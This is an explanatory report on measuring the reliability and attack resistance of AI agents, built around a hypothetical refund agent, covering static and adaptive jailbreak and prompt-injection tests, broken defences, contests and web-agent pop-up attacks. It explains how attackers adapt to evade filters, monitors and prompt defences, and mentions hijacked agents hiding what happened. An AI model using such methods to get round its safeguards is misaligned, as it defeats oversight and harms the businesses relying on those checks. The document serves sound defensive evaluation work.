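The actions Yang tested came from fixed collections, and nobody adapted them to the safeguards. Yang acknowledges that someone who knows which patterns the rules search for can word a harmful action to avoid them all. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the bad actions in one collection, which covered topics the rules weren't designed for. Yang therefore warns against relying on the near-independence of rules and judges to protect against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs for a particular defence and revises in response to it.

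In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) used adaptive attacks to test seven safeguards around a small open model. One safeguard read the model's internal activity and was good at separating harmful requests from harmless ones in ordinary testing. It blocked none of the adaptive attacks, because the search for an attack shifted its scores into the harmless range. Estimates of the whole stack's strength based on measurements of each safeguard alone were too optimistic in every comparison precise enough to tell.

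The safeguards tended to fail on the same harmful requests. But the correlation between their failures was no higher, within the precision of the experiment, than the 0.62 correlation between two runs of the same attack on the model without safeguards. Among pairs of safeguards that didn't include a separate classifier of harmful text, the difficulty of the requests accounted for 71% of the association. Variation in difficulty may therefore be a bigger problem than any flaw the safeguards share.

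*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) describes a defense that combines protective instructions in the prompt with a check in which the model rereads its own reply. On a fixed set of attacks, 9.7% succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B and 4.0% against Llama-3.1-8B. When an attacker could make ten attempts at each goal, revising each time, the success rates rose to 45.0% and 11.7%.

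They also found that 73% of the goals that the attacker achieved against one prompt defence on Qwen were achievable against another. That is only modestly more than independence would predict, because the second defence failed on 60% of all goals. The attacker also wrote different prompts for each defence. These experiments are stronger evidence that adaptive attacks raise miss rates than that they make safeguards more dependent on each other. Either effect alone would make a joint miss rate calculated from fixed attacks too low.

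### Making shared failures less likely

The easiest step is to run the reviewer on a different model from the agent. Bhardwaj and colleagues' results support this, although they also suggest that switching vendors does not guarantee much diversity. Different training data should help too, since two models that learned from the same examples will probably fail on the same attacks. However, none of these experiments varied the training data alone.

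Safeguards may help more if they examine different things. In Bayoumi and colleagues' tests on Qwen with fixed attacks, one prompt defence let through 20.3% of attacks. Adding a second prompt defence lowered this only to 18.3%, while adding the check on the model's reply lowered it to 9.7%. The check helped less on Llama, where it lowered the rate from 6.0% to 4.0%. Because the model checks its own replies, this safeguard can catch only harm that the model recognises.

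For the refund agent, the best safeguard to add to the filter is probably a permission check that reads no text from the attacker. Before each payment, ordinary code looks up the price, the delivery date and any earlier refunds in the shop's own database, and refuses any payment the policy doesn't allow. Wording that might fool both the filter and the reviewer has no effect on this code. Yang's rules lack this advantage because they search text that an attacker may control. Pan and colleagues add that the agent must not be able to disable or alter such a check.

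The check can't detect whether a customer who reports a broken vase is lying. It also depends on the records it reads. If the agent can mark a return as received, an attacker can try to persuade it to do so, and the attacker's text then influences the check after all.

Repairs can also make safeguards more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may reduce the diversity between versions. If the shop trains its filter and its reviewer on the same list of known attacks, both will get better at handling those attacks but may remain weak against attacks that aren't on the list.

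### Testing the layers separately and together

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three experiments that are easy to confuse:

- Testers attack each safeguard alone, with attacks developed against it. This establishes which goals an attacker can achieve against each safeguard, but the attack that beats one may not beat another.
- Testers send the same attacks to every safeguard and record each verdict. This gives the joint miss rate that belongs in Eckhardt and Lee's formula.
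- Testers attack the assembled system. This comes closest to what a real attacker would achieve.

For the shared attacks, the reviewer has to judge even the tickets the filter blocked. Otherwise the shop can't calculate the reviewer's own miss rate. Suppose testers send 1,000 attacks and each safeguard misses 50. If the misses were independent, about two or three attacks would get past both. If 17 do, chance is not a plausible explanation, and the shop should reject the company's figure of 0.25%.

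Sorting the attacks by difficulty can help explain the excess. In the earlier example, the excess disappears once testers look at easy and hard attacks separately, so the shop should work on the hard attacks rather than search for a shared component. The result is less clear in real data. Yang found that difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the association between judges, depending on how one measures difficulty and defines a miss.

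Testing the assembled system can give a higher or lower rate than the shared attacks did. An attacker can tailor new attacks to the whole system, but each attack must get past every safeguard at once, which can be much harder. One safeguard may also change the text that the next one reads.

Testers should also count the attacks that each safeguard catches and all the others miss. Yang added rules for cloud services to the rule-based safeguard. This cut that safeguard's miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. Before counting, the shop has to decide whether handing a case to an employee is a catch or a miss. Changing that choice alone reversed five of Yang's conclusions.

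The same tests should include honest customers. For them, the safeguards behave like components in series, because a single false alarm can block a legitimate refund. Alotaibi and Ahmed's measurements of seven individual safeguards suggested that the full set would wrongly refuse 60% of a group of harmless requests, but when the safeguards ran together they refused 83%.

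## Measuring reliability in ordinary use

The claim about the refund agent is that an attacker with 200 tickets has less than a 10% chance of obtaining money that the shop doesn't owe. Suppose that the agent fails on one ordinary ticket in 2,000, always by paying money it shouldn't. An honest customer who sent 200 ordinary tickets would then receive at least one such payment with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0005)^200, or about 9.5%. If 6 of the shop's 60 testers obtained money, their 10% success rate would be too close to the honest customer's 9.5% to show whether their attacks had any effect.

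The shop should therefore test the agent without an attacker first. The failure rate in that test is the baseline, and the damage from an attack is the increase over it. For example, testers who plant instructions in product reviews should also run the same tickets with clean reviews, since the agent may occasionally disclose an address even without an attack. The shop also needs a baseline to judge its safeguards, because a filter that stops every attack but also blocks a third of honest refunds is probably not worth using.

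Only some tests give a usable baseline. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes debug testing from acceptance testing. Debug testers pick hard or suspicious cases to find faults that developers can remove. Acceptance testers treat the system as if it were already in use and ask whether the evidence supports a claim about its future failures. Zhao compares this to learning to drive, where an instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres but an examiner wants something closer to everyday driving. If the shop tests only its hundred strangest tickets, it may find many faults but will badly overestimate how often customers meet them.

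Zhao illustrates the difference with a 1984 study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues measured how agents behave under natural variation and accidental faults. They divided reliability into four dimensions and used twelve metrics, each between 0 and 1. The table gives the main formula for each dimension, with an invented example.

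| Dimension | Main formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Mean over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed | Success in 4 of 5 runs gives 0.36 |
| Robustness | Accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 | 72% instead of 80% gives 0.9 |
| Predictability | 1 − mean of (c − y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure | Confidence of 0.7 on every task, with 70% correct, gives 0.79 |
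| Safety | 1 − (probability of breaking a rule × mean severity when it does) | Breaking a rule on 4% of tasks, with mean severity 0.5, gives 0.98 |

These scores deliberately separate reliability from accuracy, so an agent that fails a task in all five runs gets full marks for consistency on that task. An agent that is right only 40% of the time, however testers phrase the question, also gets full marks for robustness. Buyers therefore need to read the scores alongside the accuracy figure.

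Consistency also covers whether the agent takes the same kinds of action in each run, whether it takes them in the same order, and how much its costs vary. Predictability combines calibration and discrimination. Calibration means the agent is right 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure. Discrimination means it is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. The agent in the table is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help decide which tickets to hand to an employee.

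Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. Their separate safety score has a milder version of the same problem. It weights violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to severity, so an agent that commits a minor violation on 8% of tasks scores 0.98, the same as an agent that commits a severe violation on 2%.

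Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. From GAIA, they used 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, in which agents talk to a simulated customer, change bookings and issue refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

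Each agent attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, they set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in the output, to zero. Any remaining variation then came from sources such as rounding errors and the load on the provider's servers. To test robustness, they changed three things:

- **Wording.** GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
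- **Faults.** Each call to a tool or service had a 0.2 probability of running into a fault, such as a timeout, a server error or a refused connection.
- **Environment.** Tools returned the same information in a different format, for example with renamed fields or "2:00 PM" in place of "14:00:00".

After each task the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o read the transcripts for broken rules.

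### What the study found

Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again under identical conditions. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

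Most models coped well with faults and format changes, but they varied widely in how well they handled paraphrases. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that an agent can handle a broken tool but have trouble with a reworded request. But the fault test may have been fairly gentle. After a fault, the call could be retried up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. Only about one fault in ten would survive all three retries, and lasting failures affected about 2% of calls.

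Paraphrases reduced accuracy most on GAIA, where an agent that misreads a question can run an entirely different search. On τ-bench, where few sequences of actions are valid, most leading models lost little accuracy. This is mildly reassuring for the shop, since the refund agent's job is much more like the tasks in τ-bench.

Recent models are better calibrated, especially Claude models. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying their failures. A shop that sent only the "unsure" tickets to employees would therefore be taking a risk with most of these models.

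Recent models also broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, which is what the shop is worried about. One rule required agents to resist customers who press for exceptions. Such pressure is close to an attack, but the study included no deliberate attempts to break the agents.

Over the two years the models span, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent capable enough to always be right would also be reliable, but point out that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks.

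The evidence has several weaknesses. The study used only 26 τ-bench tasks, so a single task changes an accuracy score by almost four percentage points. It ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different scaffold might change the results. A temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings people use. A language model judged safety. The study does not cover models released since May 2026.

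There is some evidence that agents that do well on these tests may still be easy to attack. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a Stanford project that compared more than 500 image classifiers on five measures of reliability, including resistance to adversarial inputs. Almost every change to training improved only one measure. The main exception was starting from a model already trained on a broader task. All large language models have had such training, so the result may not carry over to them, but it is a good reason to measure resistance to attack separately.

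### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Low consistency matters more or less depending on how many chances the agent gets. If an agent succeeds on a ticket with probability p, and its runs are independent, then

P(at least one success in k runs) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

P(success in all k runs) = p^k.

Researchers call these pass@k and pass^k. They are equal for a single run, but the gap between them grows quickly with more runs. The table shows both for the two agents from the beginning that each got 90 of 100 test tickets right, one with random failures and one that always failed on the same ten tickets.

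| Runs per ticket | Random failures: at least one success | Random failures: every run succeeds | Fixed failures: either measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 73% | 90% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 35% | 90% |

A programmer who can ask for ten drafts, run them all and keep one that works should care about the first measure. The second matters more for the shop, because the shop pays out on the agent's first decision and ten customers with the same problem expect the same answer. A developer who reports only pass@10 could make the agent with random failures look nearly perfect, although it treats all ten customers correctly only about a third of the time.

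Someone trying to exploit the agent needs only one failure. Anyone who submits the same ticket ten times to the agent with random failures has a 65% chance of seeing at least one.

### Weighting failures by use

The earlier sum for routine and odd tickets works just as well with more groups. Suppose the shop sorts its tickets into three cells, or groups of similar inputs:

| Cell | Share of tickets | Failure probability | Product |
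|---|---|---|---|
| Whole order returned | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Part of an order returned | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| Part of an order returned, paid partly by gift card | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| All tickets | 1.00 | | 0.00218 |

The overall failure probability is about 0.22%, or one ticket in 460. A test with equal numbers from each cell would have produced an estimate of 6.7%, about thirty times too high.

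Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, turned this kind of sum into a method for classifiers, which are models that assign each input to a category. Much of the later work on language models builds on the same idea. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. To choose the size, they find the smallest distance between two known examples with different labels and make the cells narrower than that.
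2. Estimate how often an input will fall in each cell, by smoothing a sample of real inputs into a continuous distribution.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell and count how many the model gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's share of use by its failure probability and add up the products.

In symbols, λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ, where Opᵢ is the share of inputs in cell i and λᵢ is the probability that the model misclassifies an input from that cell. The method also combines the uncertainty in these estimates into an upper bound on λ.

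Zhao and colleagues first tried this on points in a square, which they divided into 250 × 250 cells. The average cell had a failure probability of 0.30%, but weighting the cells by use raised the estimate to 0.49%. The classifier made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two categories, where inputs were also most common.

The classifier's error on an ordinary test set was 1.8%, more than three times the weighted estimate. Part of the gap may arise because, in cells with no known examples, the method takes the majority vote of the model's own predictions as the correct label. It therefore cannot detect when the model is wrong about nearly everything in such a cell. The method also assumes that the sample represents real use, although developers often collect training data with equal numbers of examples from each category.

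The bigger obstacle is the number of cells, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A 28 × 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit has 784 dimensions, and even two divisions per pixel would produce about 10^236 cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore compressed the images to 8 dimensions and tested only the 170,000 most used cells. At 0.43 seconds per cell, that is about 20 hours of computing. For small colour photographs, they tested 23,000 cells at 6.74 seconds each and estimated a failure probability of 23%, against an ordinary test error of 8.5%. The model misclassified slightly altered photographs much more often than the originals.

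### From classifiers to language models

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues made the method more practical for images. They tested a random sample of small regions, weighted the results by how likely each region was to come up in use, and calculated how much uncertainty the sampling added. They also applied the method to simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle, and used the estimates as evidence in an assurance case, a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it.

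Work on language models uses kinds of task as cells, because all possible text can't be divided into tiny cubes. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, give each kind of task a weight and let results on one kind inform the estimate for related kinds. They try many sets of prior beliefs about the model instead of assuming one, and report the range of estimates.

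Their data show how much the mix of questions can affect overall accuracy. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If 10% of a user's questions resemble the harder test, GPT-4o should get about 87% right overall, but if 90% do, it should get only about 59%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84%, the same change lowers expected accuracy from 89% to 85%. The 10% and 90% shares are illustrative, since nobody measured how real users divide their questions.

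Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the probability that the next n tasks all succeed. For the shop, this could be the chance of getting through a day without a failure. The measure resembles pass^k, except that the tasks are new draws from the operational profile, not repeats of one task. For the three kinds of ticket above, the chance of ten successes in a row is 97.8%. The paper's own forecasts need some caution because they put the chance of success on a single task at 0.80 to 0.87 for the four models tested, but the reported accuracies and weights imply only about 0.68 for GPT-4o.

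*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several agents working together. Three models each read official web pages on nine chemicals, ten times per chemical, and listed the hazard statements. The best of them, GPT-5-mini, made no mistakes in 90 runs. Its estimated failure probability still ranged from 0.05% to 3.6%, depending on the prior beliefs, so its estimated chance of ten successes in a row was between 69% and 99.5%. For a majority vote of all three models, that chance was lower, at 53% to 70%, because the two weaker models could outvote the best one.

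Even these ranges are probably too narrow, since ten runs on the same chemical are not independent tests. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each chemical once, the upper end for GPT-5-mini rose from 3.6% to 34%. The shop could easily make the same mistake. If it runs 100 tickets ten times each, it learns a lot about consistency, but its sample is still only 100 tickets.

Differences in wording between inputs in the same cell can also affect how often the model fails. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing only the format of a prompt moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, by up to 76 percentage points. Each cell's failure probability should therefore be an average over the wordings that customers use, weighted by how often they use each one. A paraphrase test like Princeton's can help estimate this average, but only if the paraphrases resemble real tickets.

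Zhao also recommends basing the decision on an upper confidence bound rather than on the estimate itself. For example, if the limit on serious failures is 2.5% of conversations, and testers estimate 1.8% with a 95% upper bound of 2.9%, the evidence isn't good enough to accept the system. Zhao presents all this as a research agenda, and nobody has yet tested the whole procedure on a deployed language model.

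### An attacker chooses the cell

In the shop's example, one ticket in 460 fails. If an attacker sends only gift-card tickets from the third cell, one in five will fail, about 90 times the overall rate.

A failure too rare to affect the baseline can still matter to an attacker, as with the one bad input in a million. An attacker who looks for them could exploit any of the IBM faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years.

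The 0.2 in the third cell is an average over ordinary wordings, so an attacker can exceed it. Some wordings may work every time, and an attacker can search for these and revise them based on the agent's replies. Zhao accepts that such attackers need not follow the operational profile, and asks for separate adversarial testing to support any claim about security.

The people who run that testing can still use the cells by starting with those that have the highest failure probabilities, even if few customers use them.

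### What certificates of local robustness prove

No amount of sampling can rule out a single bad input in a cell. For some models, a mathematical proof can do so within a small region. Suppose that customers upload photos of damaged goods, and a classifier decides whether the item is broken. A certificate of local robustness for one photo x is a proof that

M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x,

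where M is the classifier's verdict. With a suitable choice of distance, this could mean that no change of up to two brightness levels per pixel alters the verdict. The proof covers every such change, including ones that no attacker has thought of.

A certificate doesn't establish that the verdict is right. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a classifier that answers "dog" to every picture is perfectly robust. Each certificate also covers only one photo and its close neighbours, so it doesn't protect against a customer who sends a picture of somebody else's broken vase.

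Dong and colleagues add that a yes-or-no answer about whether any nearby input fails is of limited use for estimating reliability, so they prefer to estimate what proportion fail. If one altered photo in a billion changes the model's output, the proof fails, but ordinary customers will almost never notice. Estimating the proportion is sensible for accidental failures, but the yes-or-no answer is more valuable against an attacker, who may need only one bad input.

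The exact methods that Dong and colleagues reviewed scaled poorly with model size and the number of input dimensions, and the regions they could certify were usually smaller than the cells in the reliability method. The review is several years old, and the methods may well have improved since. Language poses a more basic difficulty, which faster computers won't remove. Zhao noted in November 2026 that two inputs can be numerically close without being the same request. Customers can also make the same request in almost entirely different words. A proof about small numerical changes would therefore not cover most of the ways a person can rewrite a ticket.

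Certificates suit the shop's photo classifier better than its language model. An attacker who can't fool the classifier with small changes to a photo can still try to get the language model to ignore the classifier's output.

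## Testing against attackers who adapt

Certificates don't cover attacks written in ordinary language, so for these the shop has to rely on experiments. Suppose the company selling the refund agent collects 1,000 attacks from research papers and fraud forums, sends each one to the agent, and reports that only four succeeded. This is a static test, because somebody wrote every attack before the test began, usually for another system. In an adaptive test, the attacker targets this particular system and keeps revising the attack until it succeeds or the budget runs out. The shop's claim is about an adaptive attacker, so the company's 0.4% attack success rate is very weak evidence for it.

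### What a fixed list measures

An attack usually gets onto a public list because it worked on an earlier model. Developers read these lists, train new models to refuse the listed attacks, and build filters to recognise them. A low success rate a year later may mean only that developers have dealt with those particular attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that this problem is worse in security than elsewhere in machine learning. A model that has fitted its training examples too closely is often still useful on similar cases, but attackers look for cases that aren't similar.

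The result also depends on where the attacks came from. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected successful prompt injections against 13 models and replayed them on all 13. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, whereas those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. If the company's list came mostly from weak models and its agent runs on a strong one, a score near zero was almost guaranteed.

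A static test can even rank safeguards wrongly. Bayoumi and colleagues compared two ways of protecting Llama-3.1-8B by adding text to its prompt. The self-reminder restates the model's safety obligations. Spotlighting marks the user's message and adds an instruction to treat it as data. On a fixed set of attacks, 8.0% succeeded against the self-reminder and 7.0% against spotlighting, a difference well within chance. When the attacker could make ten attempts at each goal, the rates were 16.3% for the self-reminder and 31.3% for spotlighting. A developer who relied on the static results could easily have chosen spotlighting, even though attackers with ten attempts beat it almost twice as often.

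Fixed lists are still useful because they take little effort to run and are repeatable. The shop can rerun one after every update to check that no old attack has started working again. A bad score is also informative, since it shows that the system is vulnerable to attacks anyone can download. Fixed attacks also sometimes work better than adaptive ones. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks against a given defence, had less success than the static attack in a few cases, mostly where the defence was already weak. Testers should therefore run both and count an attacker's goal as achieved if either succeeds.

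### How an adaptive test runs

Nasr and colleagues describe an adaptive attack as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores each by how close it came to the goal, selects the most promising, and updates the method that produces the next batch. Against the refund agent, a tester might score a ticket by whether the agent refused at once, asked for more details or started preparing a payment. The tester could also score only whether each ticket succeeded, but that would give little guidance for improving the tickets until one did.

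Four families of attack carry out this loop in different ways:

- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internals to calculate which changes to the text should help. They remain unreliable against language models, because text changes in whole words or parts of words rather than by tiny amounts.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for inputs that score well.
- Search keeps a pool of candidates, and a language model writes variations on the better ones.
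- In human red-teaming, people do all of this by judgement and experience.

In tests by Bayoumi and colleagues, adaptive attackers gained more from trying something different after each failure than from learning from the system's replies. The tests covered 100 goals with Qwen2.5-7B. Without a defence, a fixed prompt achieved 33 of the goals and an attacker with ten attempts achieved 72. When the replies were hidden, so that the attacker knew only that each attempt had failed, it still achieved 70. With the researchers' layered defence, the fixed prompt achieved 11, the attacker that saw replies achieved 48, and the attacker that did not achieved 41.

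An attack can succeed more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, runs the agent a second time on a substitute task and compares the actions from the two runs. Their search succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of MELON and 95% with a full description of it. This is a reason for the shop to give its testers a full description of its own defence, as its claim already requires.

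### Twelve defences that had looked strong

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

| Kind of defence | Defences attacked | Result of adaptive attacks |
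|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate models that filter inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90% or more for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks that depend on a secret | MELON, Data Sentinel | 76% to 95% for MELON; over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task for Data Sentinel |

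The success rates of static and adaptive attacks differed most against spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, a defense that repeats the user's request after any outside text. Nasr and colleagues tested both defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office and travel tasks while reading content that may contain injected instructions. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

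The 1% success rate for static attacks was only partly due to spotlighting. The model's developers had already trained it to resist prompt injection, and only 5% of the static attacks succeeded without spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting made very little difference even to static attacks, which succeeded 28% of the time with it and 30% without.

But two defences did help on GPT-5 Mini, where the search achieved 75% of its goals without a defence, 47% with spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues say that prompting defences gave no improvement over the undefended model. That is fair for most of the models they tested, but seems too strong for this one. They expect that a bigger search budget would have broken GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this.

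They warn that the rates are not comparable across defences, so the table should not be read as a ranking. Where they could, they followed each original paper's own test, so benchmarks and definitions of success varied. They also picked for each defence the attacks they thought most likely to work. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that two attack success rates are comparable if they estimate comparable quantities and each is a valid measurement of its own quantity. Otherwise the comparison is like calling a new drug better because more of its patients were alive after two years than patients on the old drug after three. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that using the same attack goals and the same judge is not enough, because one attack may still have had a far larger budget.

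Later studies mostly agree, although the size of the gap varies. *MetaPI* (2026) tested several defences that had kept attack success near zero on AgentDojo with almost no loss of usefulness. Under adaptive attack, none of them was both highly secure and highly useful. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the average success rate of the best attack on each defence rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small model, and by 11.5 percentage points on another. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a jailbreak detector that still caught 85% of attacks optimised against it. That is encouraging, but the same team built both the detector and the attack, and several of the 12 defences had also passed their own developers' tests.

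The most important gap in this evidence is about defences outside the model. Some systems plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text, so that the text can't change the plan. Nasr and colleagues left these out of their tests because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such systems suit only some tasks and are noticeably less useful. The shop's permission check belongs to the same broad class. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that developers have tested this class mainly on attacks fixed before the defences existed, and that nobody has yet done systematic, independent adaptive tests. AutoDojo found some attacks that beat such defences, more often where a language model made one of the decisions. There are good reasons in principle to expect the permission check to resist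 attacks better than a filter, but the shop should still have someone attack it.

### Contests between people

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison somewhat favors people, since it compares the combined results of many participants with a single run of a program. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

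Dziemian and colleagues describe a larger contest, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, most of them released in 2025, through content that the models read while working as agents. In nearly all the scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final reply also hid what had happened. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

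These figures are shares of attempts, whereas an attack success rate usually means a share of goals. Counted by goal, participants succeeded on 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) with Claude Opus 4.5 and on all 37 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A buyer who sees a success rate needs to know the denominator, because the same contest gives Claude Opus 4.5 a rate of 0.5% by attempt and 35% by goal.

Success rates from contests are also hard to interpret because people choose which challenges to attempt and how long to persist, and a few skilled participants account for many of the successes. Techniques spread as the contest runs, so a model that joins late may face attackers who have already practised on others. Zou and colleagues note that this could have inflated the rate for OpenAI's o3 in their contest. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without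 a defence and 23.8% succeeded with the PromptGuard filter in place. A filter that only blocks inputs can hardly make a model easier to attack, so the difference probably reflects who attempted which challenge, and when.

A contest is therefore very good for finding out whether a breach is possible, but poor for estimating how often one attacker would succeed. To estimate that rate, the shop should assign testers to systems at random and give them equal time and tickets, as in its plan for 60 testers.

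### A benchmark for web agents

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) introduces AdaptiveVPI, a benchmark that tests how web-browsing agents cope with deceptive pop-ups. The agent is doing an ordinary task, such as finding the cheapest television on a shopping site, when a pop-up that looks like a routine notice appears on the page. Its button leads to a download, a sign-in page or a permission request that the attacker controls, but the screenshot doesn't show this.

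The benchmark combines ten websites, six pop-ups and three harmful outcomes, which makes 180 pages for each of two kinds of agent. A computer-use agent works from screenshots alone. A browser-use agent also gets a list of the elements on the page that it can click or type in. Zhang and colleagues' main measure, compromise, is the share of runs in which the agent performs the harmful action before the defence raises an alarm or blocks it.

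The adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, including its prompts and decision rules, but has no access to its code or parameters. A language model rewrites the pop-up and adjusts the page's appearance based on the defence's response to the previous version. It has at most ten rounds for each page and defence, including one for the original page. Zhang and colleagues then test the chosen page in three new runs, which is sensible because a page that worked once during the search may have done so by chance.

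The adaptive attacks compromised the browser-use agent in 92.0% of runs and the computer-use agent in 91.9%, averaged over all defences. These averages are less informative than they look. The original pages had already compromised the undefended agents in 89.3% and 92.0% of runs, and most of the defences barely reduced that. Adaptation mattered mainly for the few defences that had worked:

| Defence | Browser-use, fixed pages | Browser-use, adaptive | Computer-use, fixed pages | Computer-use, adaptive |
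|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| WARD-2B, which classifies the page | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard, which inspects the screenshot | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, which checks actions against the task | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-context defence, which shows the agent examples | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

SnapGuard scored well on the fixed pages partly by accident. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of the page's visual complexity, so it was mostly responding to the layout rather than the deception.

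WARD-2B's results illustrate how quickly a fixed list of attacks goes out of date. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on pop-ups from an older benchmark, where the harmful instruction is explicit. It stopped all of them, so a developer using only that benchmark would have seen a perfect score. But it stopped almost none of the new pop-ups, even before anyone had adapted them to WARD-2B.

The agent and the attacker both ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The adapted pages also worked more than 80% of the time on two other models, of 12 and 30 billion parameters, under every defence. None of these models is close to the strongest of late 2026. Anthropic's Opus 5 might do much better on these pages, given its record in browser tests. The benchmark is good evidence of how well the defences work, particularly on small models.

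### How strong the attacker should be

Many developers object that these tests assume an attacker who doesn't exist, because real attackers pay for each query, risk losing their accounts and rarely have a description of the safeguards. Dziemian and colleagues partly agree. They treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injected message, not an estimate of how often attacks happen, because their participants saw the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

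The objection has some merit, but it applies less to these experiments than one might expect. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 queries per goal, but on the AgentDojo tests the median number needed for a first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. Bayoumi and colleagues allowed ten attempts and Zhang and colleagues ten rounds, and their attackers were small models. A customer who submitted 200 tickets in an evening could match most of these numbers.

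Tests with and without a tight budget for the attacker measure different things. Testing against a very strong attacker shows whether a defence works at all. If the defence holds, the developer can expect weaker attackers to fail too. If it doesn't, its protection depends on attackers giving up, and the developer still has to find out how soon they would. A test with a budget shows how well the defence protects against the attackers it is likely to face. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) suggests that future work should compare the value of an attack's result with the effort the attack takes.

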